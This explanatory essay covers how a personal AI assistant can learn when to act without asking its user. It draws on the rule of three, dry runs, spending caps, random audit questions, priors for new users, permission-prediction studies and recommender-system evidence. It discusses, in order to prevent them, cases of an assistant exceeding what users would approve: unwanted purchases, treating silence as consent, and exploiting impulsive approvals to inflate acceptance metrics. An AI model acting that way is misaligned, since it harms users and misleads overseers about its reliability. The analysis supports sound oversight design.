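Suppose the assistant has asked Ingrid about n similar purchases and she has approved them all. If she would refuse a share q of such purchases, the chance of n approvals in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that keeps this chance at 5% or more is about 3/n, which is the upper 95% confidence limit for q. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The approximation works for n above 30.

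In the earlier examples, Ingrid accepted up to a 2% chance of an unwanted purchase and Paul up to 0.2%. The table adds an action with a loss of 5,000, such as a large bank transfer.

| Acceptable error rate | Cases needed without an error | Time needed at one a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 3 years |
| 0.2% | 1,500 | 29 years |
| 0.02% | 15,000 | 290 years |

Even a good agent will often fail this test. An agent with a true error rate of 1%, half of what Ingrid accepts, has only a 22% chance of completing 150 cases without an error. One error raises the total number of cases needed from 150 to about 240.

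Gathering this evidence also burdens the user. The acceptable error rate is c/L, where c is the burden of a question and L is the loss from an unwanted action, so the agent needs 3L/c cases without an error to show that it is within the limit. Each case requires a question, so the total burden is 3L. This is about as bad for the user as three unwanted actions, whatever the values of c and L.

These figures assume that the user reads every prompt. If Paul would refuse only 13.6% of the purchases he doesn't want, as in Anthropic's trial, 150 approvals show only that fewer than about 15% of the purchases are unwanted. The assistant would need about 1,100 approvals to lower that limit to 2%. The figures also assume that the cases are independent, so 150 tickets for the same commuter train should count as closer to one test than to 150.

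An assistant doesn't always need a 95% limit, however. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them to make decisions. The earlier act-or-ask rule uses the average estimate of the error rate, which is lower than the upper limit. If the assistant starts by treating every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, its average estimate falls to 2% after 48 clean cases. With another common neutral starting point, which gives more weight to extreme rates, it falls to 2% after only 24. With so little data, the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. A developer who promises users a maximum error rate still needs the 95% limit.

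Under any of these standards, one person's history rarely justifies letting an agent take rare and severe actions on its own. If Paul makes one large transfer a month, collecting 15,000 clean cases would take 1,250 years. The average estimate requires at most a third as many cases, but collecting them would still take centuries.

Pooling similar actions provides more data, but it can hide how little the assistant knows about the rare, expensive ones. The assistant could count Paul's fares, hotels and groceries together as "purchases" and reach 1,500 clean cases within a few years. Suppose 1,485 of those were groceries and train tickets and only 15 were hotels. The pooled upper limit would be 0.2%, while the limit for hotels alone would be 18%. This problem will happen often, since people buy cheap things more often than expensive ones.

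A safer approach is to give similar actions partial weight, as Ou's gateway does. The developer should then check the error rate separately for each group of actions with unusually large losses. If a group is too small to check, the agent should keep asking the user about those actions.

### Probes that limit the harm

The agent can also learn from smaller tests that don't risk the whole loss. The simplest is to predict the user's answer and ask anyway. Before each question, the agent records how likely it thinks Paul is to approve, and later compares these predictions with his answers. Suppose it predicted 98% for 50 purchases and Paul refused four. If the predictions had been right, the chance of four or more refusals would have been only about 2%. Fifty answers can therefore show that an agent is overconfident, though they are too few to prove that a good one is reliable. The agent should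 not show Paul its predictions, because the agent's view strongly swayed the analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial.

A draft lets the user see a complete action before it takes effect. If Paul rewrites the second paragraph of a drafted email, the assistant learns about his style and what he wants from that email. If he sends the draft unchanged, the assistant could ask afterwards, "Would you rather I had just sent this one?" His answer helps the assistant recognize when it doesn't need to check with him first.

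For files, the equivalent is a dry run, in which the assistant lists what it would delete without deleting anything. Paul's reaction shows whether the assistant has understood what he means by "clean up". His approval should cover only the files on the list, because the same rule may match different files an hour later. Drafts aren't always private. Colleagues can read a draft in a shared document, and some calendars notify guests as soon as someone saves an invitation.

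The assistant can also announce an action and carry it out later unless the user objects. This interrupts the user less than a question does, but it works only if the user sees the notice. In the earlier example, free cancellation cut Paul's loss on an unwanted ticket from 500 to 20 if he saw the confirmation in time. The table shows what happens if he sometimes misses it.

| Chance that Paul sees the notice and cancels in time | Average loss from an unwanted ticket | Certainty needed to act without asking |
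|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 99.8% |
| 60% | 212 | 99.5% |
| 90% | 68 | 98.5% |
| 100% | 20 | 95.0% |

If Paul misses one notice in ten, the average loss is more than three times what it would be if he saw them all. Silence after a notice is also weak evidence of approval, as the mistakes in Electric Elves showed. An assistant that knows Paul is on a flight should wait until he lands or not count his silence.

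Whether an action is reversible often depends on what happens next. Paul can restore a deleted file until the Trash empties or a backup program copies the deletion. He can rebook a cancelled seat only while the airline still has one at the same price. He can revoke a colleague's access to a document, but the colleague may already have read it. Two steps that are reversible separately may not be reversible together. For example, if the assistant cancels Paul's hotel and books a new one, he can't switch back once the old hotel fills up.

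*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes an agent that first calculates its best chance of returning from each situation, then explores only where that chance is high enough. In one of the paper's examples, the agent moves east, where there is more to learn, only if it accepts a small chance of getting stuck. For an assistant, the same check would mean reading the cancellation terms and confirming that a backup exists before treating an action as reversible.

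An agent could also learn from logs which actions are permanent. Plaut and colleagues describe earlier work in which an agent uses the order of events. If it always sees one situation before another, it infers that the change can't be undone. An agent could learn this way that purged files don't return, but it could also wrongly treat an action as permanent because people rarely reverse it, even though they could.

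A small spending cap limits the loss from a bad trial, which helps to meet the conservative-bandit assumption that this loss is bounded. If a cap limits Paul's loss from an unwanted purchase to 10, the assistant needs 21 bookings in reserve instead of 571 before it tries one without asking. The cap should apply to the total as well as to each purchase and include future payments, because a $5 trial subscription can turn into $120 a year.

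What the assistant learns under a spending cap may not apply above it. Holt and Laury's participants became much more cautious when real prizes grew, so a user who is relaxed about $10 purchases may not be relaxed about $300 ones. A spending cap also doesn't prevent other kinds of loss, since it would allow a free app that requires access to Paul's contacts.

### Random questions after the agent has permission

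Even after the assistant has stopped asking Paul about most purchases, it can learn which ones he would have refused by asking random questions like those of Plaut and colleagues. It randomly picks a small share of purchases and asks him about them before buying, as it used to.

In the earlier example, Paul would have refused 18 of the 900 purchases the assistant made alone in a year. If it had asked him about a random 5% of them, or 45 purchases, it would have had a 60% chance of at least one refusal, rising to 84% if it had asked about 10%. Each refusal in a 5% sample represents about 20 unwanted purchases, so the assistant can estimate the total without relying on complaints. For Ingrid, 45 questions are slightly less bad than one unwanted purchase.

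The agent has to choose at random which purchases to ask about, because a user's answers about doubtful purchases don't represent their answers about others. The questions should look like the agent's usual ones, since labeling a prompt "routine check" encourages the user to approve it without much thought.

An assistant that asks at random is slow to notice when a user changes his mind. Suppose Paul starts to dislike half the fares he used to accept. If the assistant has a 5% chance of asking about each fare, it will get its first refusal at the 40th fare on average, after buying 19 that he didn't want. If it asks half the time, the first refusal will come at the fourth fare on average, after one unwanted purchase. One unwanted purchase may be acceptable for bus tickets, but the assistant should keep asking every time about the nonrefundable flights that would each cost Paul 500.

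## What to assume about a new user

When Sofia asks her new assistant to book a flight, it has none of her past answers to learn from. It must either buy the ticket or ask her first, and whichever it does, it assumes something about how much risk she accepts.

### Three kinds of cold start

With a new user such as Sofia, the assistant has a record of what other people have approved but no information about her. The reverse is true of a new kind of action. If the developer adds the ability to file expense claims, Paul's assistant has plenty of information about him, but no one has yet approved or refused a claim.

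A known user can also enter a new context. Suppose Ingrid has let the assistant email her friends for a year and now connects it to her work account. Because it has hundreds of her answers about emails, it may fail to detect that it has hardly any information about how she treats clients. Ou's gateway would become less certain and ask her more often, but only if the developer recorded which account each email came from.

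### Combining a prior with a few answers

Other people's answers can give the assistant a prior, which is what it assumes about Sofia before it has any data from her. A simple way to use a prior is to count it as a number of answers she has already given:

estimated approval rate = (prior rate × prior weight + her approvals) / (prior weight + her answers)

Suppose people approve 60% of fares like hers and the prior counts as much as ten answers. The assistant then starts as if Sofia had approved six fares and refused four. If she approves the first four fares it shows her, the count becomes ten approvals out of 14, and the estimate rises only to 71%.

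The right weight depends on how much people differ. The table uses the beta distribution, the standard model for an unknown rate, with an average approval rate of 60% throughout.

| Standard deviation of users' approval rates | Weight of the prior | Estimate after four approvals | Estimate after four refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 100 answers | 62% | 58% |
| 15 points | 10 answers | 71% | 43% |
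| 35 points | 1 answer | 92% | 12% |

Sofia's first four approvals are mostly luck if nearly everyone approves about 60% of fares, but if some people approve almost everything and others very little, they show which group she belongs to. A developer can estimate this spread from existing users' records. A wrong guess can greatly change how many approvals the assistant needs. If the 60% average is given a weight of ten, Sofia would have to approve 190 fares in a row before the estimate reached Ingrid's threshold of 98%. With a weight of one, she would need 19.

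For an action that nearly everyone approves, the estimate can start at the threshold, but the assistant should still ask once. If 98% of people always allow something and 2% never do, an assistant that doesn't ask will be wrong about the same 2% every time.

### Predicting answers from similar users

Collaborative filtering predicts a user's answers from those of similar people instead of from the population average. Its data form a table with a row for each user, a column for each request and most cells empty. To guess whether Sofia would give a booking site her passport number, the software looks at how people whose other answers match hers responded to that request. It usually learns a short list of numbers for each user and each request, and predicts approval when the two lists combine to give a high score. It can't make a useful prediction for a user with an empty row or a request with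 an empty column, so it helps only after the first few answers.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the method on permissions to share data. They recruited 205 people in the US to train an imaginary assistant. Participants saw hypothetical scenarios, such as a request to book a trip, and said whether the assistant could share particular data with a particular tool. They could answer "always" or "never", or they could say yes or no for now and ask to be consulted next time. On average, they chose "always" for 34% of requests and "never" for 11%, so they wanted the assistant to ask again for more than half.

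The researchers combined collaborative filtering with in-context learning, in which a language model is given examples in its prompt instead of being retrained. The prompt contained the user's background, their past decisions and the most confident predictions from collaborative filtering. The test covered 7,563 "always" or "never" decisions by 181 people, and 69% of the decisions were approvals. The first row of the table gives the result for a rule that allows everything.

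| What the model knew about the user | Accuracy | Refusals wrongly allowed | Approvals wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (allow everything) | 69.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Background only | 66.9% | 31% | 34% |
| Background and decisions from 1–4 scenarios | 77.7% | 25% | 21% |
| Background and decisions from 4–16 scenarios | 85.1% | 15% | 15% |

Without any past decisions, the model was less accurate than the rule that allows everything, although that rule gets every refusal wrong. Giving the model decisions from one to four scenarios raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. Most of the gain came from recognising more approvals, and the share of refusals it wrongly allowed fell more slowly.

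When the model decided only the cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these were only 25.9% of requests. For every 100 requests, an assistant using it would get one or two wrong and leave about 74 to the user. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better at high confidence, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests. Either error rate would be too high for Ingrid if all the errors were false allows, though some would only withhold data she was willing to share.

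Across all requests, the model made no wrong approvals for 37% of users, but for 52% it allowed more than a tenth of what they had refused. It did worst with people whose answers varied between areas of life. One person shared freely in travel, health and smart-home scenarios but usually refused in social, financial and shopping ones. The model applied each pattern to the other group of scenarios and was right only 49% of the time.

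The model also did worse on decisions that divided people, where it was needed most. It correctly predicted only 59% of decisions about payment details, compared with all of those about fitness goals, on which almost everyone agreed. The test was also easier because it left out the "ask me next time" answers, so the model never had to predict when someone wanted to be asked. And some of the answers it learned from were probably mistakes. When Wu and colleagues included data that a task didn't require, participants who believed it was necessary agreed to share it 78% of the time. A prior built from those answers would repeat the mistake in decisions made for Sofia.

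Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, used the same data for a stricter test. They predicted the answers of 51 people who were not in the model's training data, using only background information such as demographics and trust in AI. They kept the "ask me" answers and predicted whether a person would choose "always". Given one "always" answer and one other answer, the model ranked the "always" answer higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 77% for a set of users invented by ChatGPT, so tests on artificial users may make new users look easier to predict than they are.

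### Privacy profiles on phones

Researchers faced a similar problem with phone apps, which ask for access to things like contacts and location. In *A Personalized Privacy Assistant for Mobile App Permissions*, Liu, Andersen and colleagues wrote that a typical user might have to set 100 or more permissions, and concluded that people differ too much for any default settings to be good. But in *Modeling Users' Mobile App Privacy Preferences*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2014) grouped people with similar preferences and found that a small number of profiles captured much of the variety.

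*Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016) tested an assistant with 72 people on their own Android phones. The assistant asked a few questions, assigned a profile and suggested settings. *Systematic Review on Privacy Categorization* (2023) reports that there were seven profiles, and that 49 participants received recommendations while 23 served as a control group. Users adopted 78.7% of the suggestions. Despite daily reminders to review their settings, they later changed only 5.1% of the ones they had adopted.

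The adoption rate alone is weak evidence that the profiles were right, since people often follow a recommendation just because it is offered, as the analysts did in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial. The low rate of later changes is stronger evidence because the reminders gave people repeated chances to object, though some may have kept a setting because changing it was too much trouble.

If an assistant sorts users into more profiles, it has to ask more questions at the start but fewer later. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Smullen, Feng and colleagues, 2020) measured this with survey answers from 994 Android users. The software grouped similar people, made a recommendation only where at least 80% of a group agreed, and otherwise asked the user. With just two or four profiles, the groups were so mixed that it could rarely make a recommendation.

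A simulated user with 36 apps would face 324 decisions. With 14 profiles, about 45 questions were enough for 85% accuracy, including the few needed to assign the profile. The researchers assumed that every question was answered correctly, so the remaining 15%, or about 49 decisions, would all be mistakes the software made without asking. That may be tolerable for a calendar permission that the user can switch off again, but users would soon abandon an assistant that made 49 unwanted purchases.

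### Choosing the first questions

*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes how YouTube Music asks new users to pick artists they like. The researchers note that people may give up if the artists are unfamiliar or too similar to each other.

Questions that everyone answers the same way waste a new user's patience. *T-RECS* (2021), which describes a recommender-system simulator, points out that popular items reveal the least about an individual because almost everybody likes them. *Eliciting New Wikipedia Users' Interests via Automatically Mined Questionnaires* (2019) says a common remedy is to ask about the items users disagree on most.

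Disagreement isn't enough, however, if the answer doesn't help to predict other answers. Suppose half of new users are relaxed about purchases in general and half are cautious. Sofia's assistant is considering two questions:

- "May I buy train tickets without asking?" Of relaxed users, 95% say yes, compared with 25% of cautious ones.
- "May I choose your seat without asking?" Half of each group says yes.

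People disagree slightly more about seats, where they split evenly, than about train tickets, where they split 60% to 40%. But a "yes" about seats leaves the assistant as unsure as before about which group Sofia is in. A "yes" about train tickets raises the probability that she is relaxed from 50% to 79%, and a "no" lowers it to about 6%.

The best second question depends on the first answer, so many systems arrange their questions in a decision tree. *Pairwise and Attribute-Aware Decision Tree-Based Preference Elicitation for Cold-Start Recommendation* (2025) describes a tree in which the user can like an item, dislike it or not know it, and each reply leads to a different next question. The third option would suit an assistant too, since Sofia may have no view yet on whether it should file her expenses. The paper also found it more effective to ask about both single items and attributes,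 such as film genres. Asking Sofia about all refundable purchases would cover more future decisions than asking about a particular hotel, though her answer might leave out exceptions.

### New actions and new contexts

When a known user meets a new kind of action, an agent can sometimes deduce from their earlier decisions whether they would accept it. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who let a bank have their full Social Security number to open an account. If the same bank asks for part of the number for the same purpose, the earlier approval covers the request, because part of the number is less sensitive than the whole. The paper's system, ARIEL, uses a language model to rank data by sensitivity, among other things, and fixed rules to decide whether an earlier answer settles the new request.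 If none does, it asks the user. Compared with a language model that simply read the past decisions, ARIEL reduced the error in recognising acceptable requests by up to 40.6%. This error was measured by the F1 score, which combines missed approvals and wrong ones.

If Paul approved a $300 nonrefundable fare, the assistant can reasonably infer that he would have accepted the same seat for $250, but not that he would accept one for $350. The inference holds only if the rest of the request stays the same, and a language model may overlook a difference that matters to Paul, such as a longer connection.

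Dependencies between actions also limit what an assistant can assume. Cui and colleagues arrange permissions so that an agent may place an order only if it may also fill the shopping cart and use the credit card. Their model never gives an action a higher probability of approval than any permission it requires. If Paul has refused access to his card, the assistant concludes that he doesn't want it to use a new shopping tool that needs the card. If he has granted access, the assistant still has to ask about the tool.

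An old answer can be misleading in a new context, even when the action is the same. Smullen and colleagues asked people whether an app could have their location, first without giving a reason and then for specific purposes. When no reason was given, people answered much as they did for the app's basic functions, but very differently from how they answered for advertising. They had apparently assumed a harmless purpose. Ingrid may likewise have approved emails to friends because she assumed nothing important was at stake, which she never had any reason to mention. When the recipient, the account or the purpose changes, the assistant should give her old answers less weight and treat them as a prior.

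### Guessing from age and other personal traits

Before Sofia has answered anything, the assistant may know her age and could start from the average for her age group. In the study by Wu and colleagues, people under 25 chose "always" for 35% of requests, and people over 55 did so for 25.5%. Smullen and colleagues found that marital status strongly predicted decisions about phone permissions, with divorced, widowed and never-married people more likely to refuse.

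Such differences are a weak guide to any one person. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) had nine language models predict how 1,000 people had answered questions in five earlier privacy studies. Giving the models only a person's demographics barely changed accuracy. In the three studies that recorded demographics, also adding experience with AI and stated attitudes raised average accuracy from 36% to 41%, on questions that mostly had four or five possible answers. The models were least accurate for people who used AI heavily. The researchers suspect that the models treated familiarity with AI as a sign of willingness to share data, when these users were often more restrictive.

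Even an accurate group average can be unfair to individuals. Suppose the assistant uses the age averages above as priors worth ten answers each. A 24-year-old who approves ten requests in a row reaches an estimate of 67.5%. A 60-year-old who behaves the same way has to approve 13 to reach that figure. The older user gets extra questions because of what other people her age have said. The younger one may get false allows and, because the assistant asks her less, has fewer chances to show that she is cautious. Removing age from the data may not solve this if the assistant can still see things that vary with age, such as how many apps someone uses.

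Smullen and colleagues also note that people may not want to reveal their marital status to get help with privacy settings. Their fallback, asking a few more questions about preferences, seems better from the start because it avoids the unfairness and past decisions predict more. Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, had a language model summarise each person's earlier answers in a short description. Predictions from these descriptions were 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate than predictions without personal information, and reached 87% accuracy on one dataset. The descriptions also reproduced the overall results of other surveys from a few years earlier or later, but did worse when the gap was nearly a decade, so a developer's prior about the whole population also goes out of date.

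### An average, cautious or chosen default

An assistant needs a default risk tolerance until it has enough answers from a new user to estimate theirs. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish agents that copy their user's attitude to risk from tools whose risk settings the developer chooses. Every assistant starts as the second kind, so the developer has to choose the default.

The default for a new user should be more cautious than the average user's risk tolerance, because a mistake harms a cautious user far more than a question bothers a tolerant one. Suppose half of new users are like Ingrid, who accepts a 2% chance of an unwanted booking to avoid a question, and half are like Paul, who accepts 0.2%. Their average tolerance is 1.1%, so an assistant that used it would book without asking whenever it was more than 98.9% sure the user wanted the booking. But an unwanted booking is as bad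 as 50 questions for Ingrid and 500 for Paul, or 275 on average, so the threshold that minimises average harm is 1 − 1/275, or about 99.6%.

The table shows the total loss over 100 bookings, each with a 99% chance that the user wants it. Users answer one extra question at the start if they choose their own default.

| Default | Ingrid | Paul | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tolerance: book without asking | 50 | 500 | 275 |
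| More cautious: ask every time | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chosen correctly by the user | 51 | 101 | 76 |

Letting users choose is best here if no more than about 11% choose the wrong option. Beyond that, the damage to people like Paul who mistakenly pick the bold setting outweighs the savings. New users may also choose badly because they don't yet know how reliable the assistant is. *Towards Usable Privacy Management for IoT TAPs* (2025) suggests a compromise for connected home devices, where the user reviews a summary of the profile that seems to fit best and then adjusts it.

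The table supports the common view that too much caution is the lesser error. Excess caution is also easier to correct, because each answer Ingrid gives helps the assistant ask less, and she can tell it to stop asking. An assistant that starts out too bold gets little feedback.

However, the figures for the cautious default are based on people reading the questions. At 99% confidence, where acting without asking loses 275 on average, asking is better only if users catch at least 36% of the bookings they don't want. In Anthropic's trial, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. At that rate, asking every time would lose 328 on average, which is worse than never asking. At the 60% that Yan found among people who approved every action, it would lose 210, which is still better than never asking.

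Approval fatigue will probably push people from the second situation towards the first if the questions never stop, so a cautious default works best when it is temporary. Sofia's assistant should ask about her first few purchases of each kind, while she is still curious about what it does, and use her answers to stop asking about the cheap, reversible ones within days. It can prepare expensive or permanent actions and wait for her to start them, which protects her without giving her more prompts to read.

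## Evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems predict which films, videos or posts each person will like, usually based on their past ratings, clicks and viewing time, then show the ones with the highest scores. These systems have far more data about each user than an assistant will have about Paul, so they are a good test of how much behaviour can reveal.

### How consistent people's answers are

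People often rate the same item differently on different occasions, as Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) showed in *I Like It... I Like It Not*. This limits how accurate any prediction can be. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, a study of users of a commercial film site, uses the term "magic barrier" for the lowest error any algorithm could achieve. If Paul's ratings vary by about half a star around his real opinion, a system that predicted his real opinion exactly would still miss his next rating by about half a star.

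Approvals have a similar barrier. Suppose Paul would allow a certain fare on 99% of days and refuse it on the rest, for reasons the assistant can't see. If asked about that fare on two separate days, he would give different answers about 2% of the time (2 × 0.99 × 0.01), and the assistant could never be more than 99% sure of his approval. The assistant could reach his threshold of 99.8% only if his answers differed no more than 0.4% of the time. For Ingrid's threshold of 98%, the answers could differ about 4% of the time.

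The assistant should therefore keep asking about actions on which Paul contradicts himself. It could find them by repeating a few questions some weeks apart. A few repeats can't measure a rate as low as 0.4%, but they can reveal gross inconsistency. In *Rate it again*, Amatriain and colleagues used repeated ratings to reduce the noise in a recommender's data. Repeating a question is most useful just before the assistant stops asking about a whole class of actions.

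### Asking about a specific item

The film site MovieLens asked members on its homepage how they would rate particular films they hadn't seen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, compared 551 of these guesses with the ratings the members entered at least a day later. They also tested the site's predictions and several models they had trained on up to 33 million ratings.

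| Predictor | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Best combination of models and other data | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Matrix factorization, a form of collaborative filtering | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

Adding a member's guess about a film to the models' existing inputs reduced the squared error by 26%. The member's earlier guesses about other films could not replace that guess. This suggests that even a detailed profile of Paul won't replace asking him about a particular fare, because he may know something about the trip that his record doesn't contain. But on old films with many ratings, the models did as well as the members or better, so an assistant may gain little from asking Paul about a purchase he makes every week.

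The guesses may have influenced the later ratings, since people like to be consistent. However, some members guessed about films they had rated long before and apparently forgotten, and those guesses still correlated at 0.67 with the old ratings. A more serious limit is that only 2% of guesses were followed by a rating, mostly because members watch few of the films a site asks about. The result therefore applies to films people chose to watch.

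Members also ignored 98.8% of the prompts. An approval prompt that stops a task until the user answers would get more replies, but some people who would ignore a question on a homepage would click "allow" just to make the prompt go away.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Most large platforms rank items by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and viewing time. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives people what they say they want. For each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the ten posts that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

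Users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and its political choices 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Similarly, if a developer judged an assistant by how many suggestions Paul accepts, the assistant could do well on that measure even if Paul rated its choices little better, or worse.

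Single actions can also mislead a recommender. One person interviewed for *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024) searched for adult products once out of curiosity and kept getting embarrassing recommendations. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that people sometimes flag a video as unwanted after watching it for a long time. An assistant would make the same mistake if it treated time spent reading about a risky fare as interest in buying it.

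Stated preferences also have problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted, the feeds contained less anger and less hostility towards the user's own political side, but about as much hostility towards the other side. Users can sincerely want things that are bad for other people, which matters when an assistant sends emails for them.

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected evidence from a workshop with staff from seven platforms. They recommend asking a random sample of users about specific items, since a small share of users produces most of the clicks. But it is hard to predict from these answers how other users would respond. One platform's predictions of survey answers typically correlated at only about 0.2 with the real ones. Small changes in wording also altered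 the answers.

The same evidence shows that short tests can give the wrong result. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the rules that demoted low-quality posts. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted sensationalist videos, viewing time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks but had recovered by three months.

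A developer who tests an assistant that asks fewer questions could easily be misled in this way. If each user makes one purchase a week and 2% of purchases are unwanted, 96% of users will have no unwanted purchases in a two-week test and will notice only that the assistant asks fewer questions.

### A model of impulsive choice

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a well-meaning platform can make its users worse off by giving them more of what they choose. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

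In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each item, the impulsive side may carry on to the next one automatically. If it doesn't, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The model counts only the reflective side's benefit as the user's real benefit. Let n be the average number of items the user wants to see, v the value of each, w the value of the time it takes, and m the average number of further items the user sees on impulse. Then:

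- average session length = n + m
- average benefit to the user = n(v − w) − mw

If i is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue, m is i/(1 − i). The table uses n = 5, v = 3 and w = 1, except in the last row, where better content raises n to 9.

| Content | Chance of an impulse | Items seen | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 5 | 10 |
| More tempting | 50% | 6 | 9 |
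| More tempting still | 80% | 9 | 6 |
| Extremely tempting | 90% | 14 | 1 |
| Beyond the user's limit | 92% | 0 | 0 |
| Better, without temptation | 0% | 9 | 18 |

Two of these versions produce sessions of nine items, but one gives the user three times the benefit of the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. As the platform makes the content more tempting, engagement rises until the user expects a visit to do more harm than good and quits altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

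Suppose the assistant offers Paul a seat upgrade just before each payment, and he usually accepts because he is in a hurry. Until he disconnected the assistant, his record would look like that of someone who loves upgrades. The researchers suggest checking behaviour against surveys. The assistant could ask Paul a week later whether he was glad he bought the upgrade, and rely less on his quick approvals if he often says no.

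The model assumes that a person's reflective side is right, which some people would dispute in their own case. It also probably fits small, quick decisions better than large ones, since Paul may approve a $12 upgrade on impulse but think hard about a $300 fare.

### Learning from behaviour the system has shaped

A recommender gets feedback only on what it shows. If it shows Sofia thrillers and she watches some, it learns that she likes them and shows her more, but it learns nothing about the comedies it left out. Engineers call this a closed feedback loop. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, stresses that estimates of what viewers like must account for the influence of the recommendations themselves.

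A feedback loop between what a user watches and what a recommender shows can form quickly. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, set up TikTok accounts that searched for a topic, watched 25 videos about it, and then scrolled through 200 recommended videos, watching only those on the topic. Sports betting made up 44.5% of the videos in one account's feed, compared with 1.5% for an account that skipped everything.

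A comparison designed to avoid the loop may still be affected by it. Milli and colleagues used posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow as their baseline, but they point out that the algorithm influences those choices. An assistant that has suggested fares to Paul for two years has the same difficulty comparing his current choices with his "natural" ones.

People also change their behaviour to control what the system learns. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) identified nine ordinary actions that people deliberately use as signals to a recommender. In *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021), a shopper without a cat talked about avoiding searches for cat food on a friend's behalf. Paul might likewise refuse a risky fare he wants this time because he fears the assistant will keep buying such fares. A "just this once" button would let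 him approve the fare without causing the assistant to overestimate his risk tolerance.

### Whether user controls work

A "Not interested" button should help if behaviour is an ambiguous guide to what users want. Three studies measured how much such controls reduce unwanted recommendations.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used simulated users that watched 40 videos on a political or religious topic, then repeated one action 40 times to try to remove the topic from their recommendations. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* collected data from 22,722 volunteers who used YouTube normally, and Popular Science reported its results for each button. Kaplan and colleagues compared TikTok accounts that rejected cooking videos with accounts that kept watching them.

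| Action | YouTube homepage, simulated users | YouTube, volunteers | TikTok, simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 88% | 11% | 84% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 49% | 43% | – |
| Remove from watch history | 77% | 29% | – |
| Dislike a video already watched | 45% | 12% | – |
| Skip videos on the topic | – | – | 48% |

The difference between 88% and 11% probably comes largely from how the users behaved. Simulated users rejected one topic repeatedly and watched nothing in the meantime, whereas real people press the button occasionally, on all sorts of videos, and may go on watching similar ones. The controls evidently work if people use them as persistently as the simulated users did.

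"Not interested" also had no significant effect on the recommendations that YouTube shows beside a video. Such a gap would be serious in an assistant. If Paul forbids nonrefundable fares, the rule has to apply to every way the assistant could buy one, including through a travel agency's booking agent.

A user's refusals can also lose their effect over time. After skipping 200 TikTok videos, some accounts began watching their old topic again. In all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs, they then got significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. The topic came back less often after accounts had used "Not interested". A feed should often follow a change of interest, but someone trying to give up gambling may not want it to respond to a single lapse. For the same reason, an agent should follow Paul's "never buy these" until he withdraws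 it.

Many people never use the controls. In the survey by Liu, Wu and Resnick, 44% of American YouTube users didn't know that "Not interested" existed. Defaults also matter. According to an internal Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 0.72% of users hid the number of likes on posts when they had to opt in, but 35% kept the numbers hidden when that was the default. An untouched permission setting is therefore poor evidence that Paul agrees with it, and most users will keep whatever risk tolerance the developer chose.

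### What a platform gains by exploring

A recommender can break the feedback loop by showing some items for which its predictions are uncertain. This usually lowers engagement at first. The benefits are hard to measure because when one group of users in an ordinary experiment discovers a good new video, the system soon recommends it to the comparison group too.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this by dividing both the users and the videos of a large short-video platform into separate groups. For one group, they reserved places in the feed for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received a certain number of positive responses, it no longer got a reserved place. Over three months, 48% more videos went on to receive another 10,000 positive responses than in the comparison group. The increase was similar for videos that reached 10 million.

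To find out whether viewers benefited from a larger choice, the researchers randomly hid part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. In a third experiment, the ranking system gave uncertain videos a better chance of appearing. Over six weeks, viewers responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose. (The platform estimated satisfaction with a model trained on surveys.)

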